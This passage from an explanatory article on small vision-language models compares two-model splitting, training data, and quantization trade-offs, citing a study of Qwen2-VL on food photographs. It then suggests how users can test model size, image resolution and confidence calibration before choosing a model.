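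Splitting the work between two models did not help by itself. Without the new training or reasoning, the two-model system did worse than the single 1.7B model, despite its additional 4B model. The gains came from training the first model in what to describe and enabling reasoning in the second.

More training data can reduce errors as much as splitting does. InternVL2.5's smallest model, which has a half-billion-parameter backbone, outscores the smaller Extract+Think system on both measures, but it was trained on 64 million visual examples, compared with 2.4 million for Extract+Think. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Alibaba trained on about 4 trillion tokens, scores 55.9 on MMStar in Alibaba's own test, higher than even the larger Extract+Think system. Splitting is therefore most attractive to developers with little data, and users who can download a well-trained small VLM have less to gain from it.

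### More parameters at lower precision

Memory often limits the choice of model before computation does. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A 2B model at 16 bits therefore needs about 4 gigabytes for its parameters, while a 7B model at 4 bits needs about 3.5. A 7B model at 16 bits needs 14 gigabytes, which leaves little room for anything else on a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

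Ferdous compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on such a card, using the clean and damaged food photographs described earlier.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, darkest images | Internal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 59% | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 80% | 0.98 |

Compressing the 2B model lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while moving from 2B to 7B at 4 bits raised it by 4.7. The compressed 7B model is more accurate than the uncompressed 2B model because its extra parameters add more accuracy than the lower precision removes. On the darkest photographs, precision made almost no difference to accuracy, but model size made a difference of about 20 points.

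Compression damaged the small model's confidence much more than its answers. Its internal AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the share of replies with a readable confidence number fell from 99% to 64%. Rounding the parameters slightly shifts the probability of every possible answer. The model's answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, but a confidence score can change with any shift. A developer who checks only accuracy after compressing a model would miss this damage.

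Ferdous concludes that users with limited memory should choose more parameters over higher precision. The advice is reasonable for these models, but it rests on 100 photographs and one model family. The study has no 7B model at 16 bits, so it can't show how much compression hurt the larger model's performance. Compression also doesn't reduce the number of parameters a 7B model uses for each token. If the limit were computation instead of memory, the 2B model could process about three times as many tokens as the 7B model.

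### What to measure before choosing a size

A user can find out which remedy suits a task by testing each one on a few hundred typical images and questions, including blurred and badly lit images, with reference answers checked by hand. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the gap between two models is about two points, so a gap of less than four points is weak evidence that either model is better.

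The most useful experiment varies the model and the image size together. Suppose it gives these invented error rates:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Images shrunk to 512 pixels | 40% | 36% |
| Full-size images | 25% | 21% |

Full-size images reduce the error rate by 15 points and the larger model reduces it by 4, so this user should pay for the extra visual tokens first. If the larger model had reduced errors more, it would be the better purchase. If neither change helped, the user should read through the wrong answers before paying for either, because the prompt or the answer key may be at fault. Running the questions once without images shows how many the model can answer from the wording alone.

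The models in the test should include a small one from the newest generation, with and without written reasoning, and a larger one at the precision that the user's hardware allows. For each, the user should record:

- the errors in each kind of question, and which correct answers of the current model the new one would lose
- how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured after any compression
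- the time and money per question, including the tokens it writes while reasoning.
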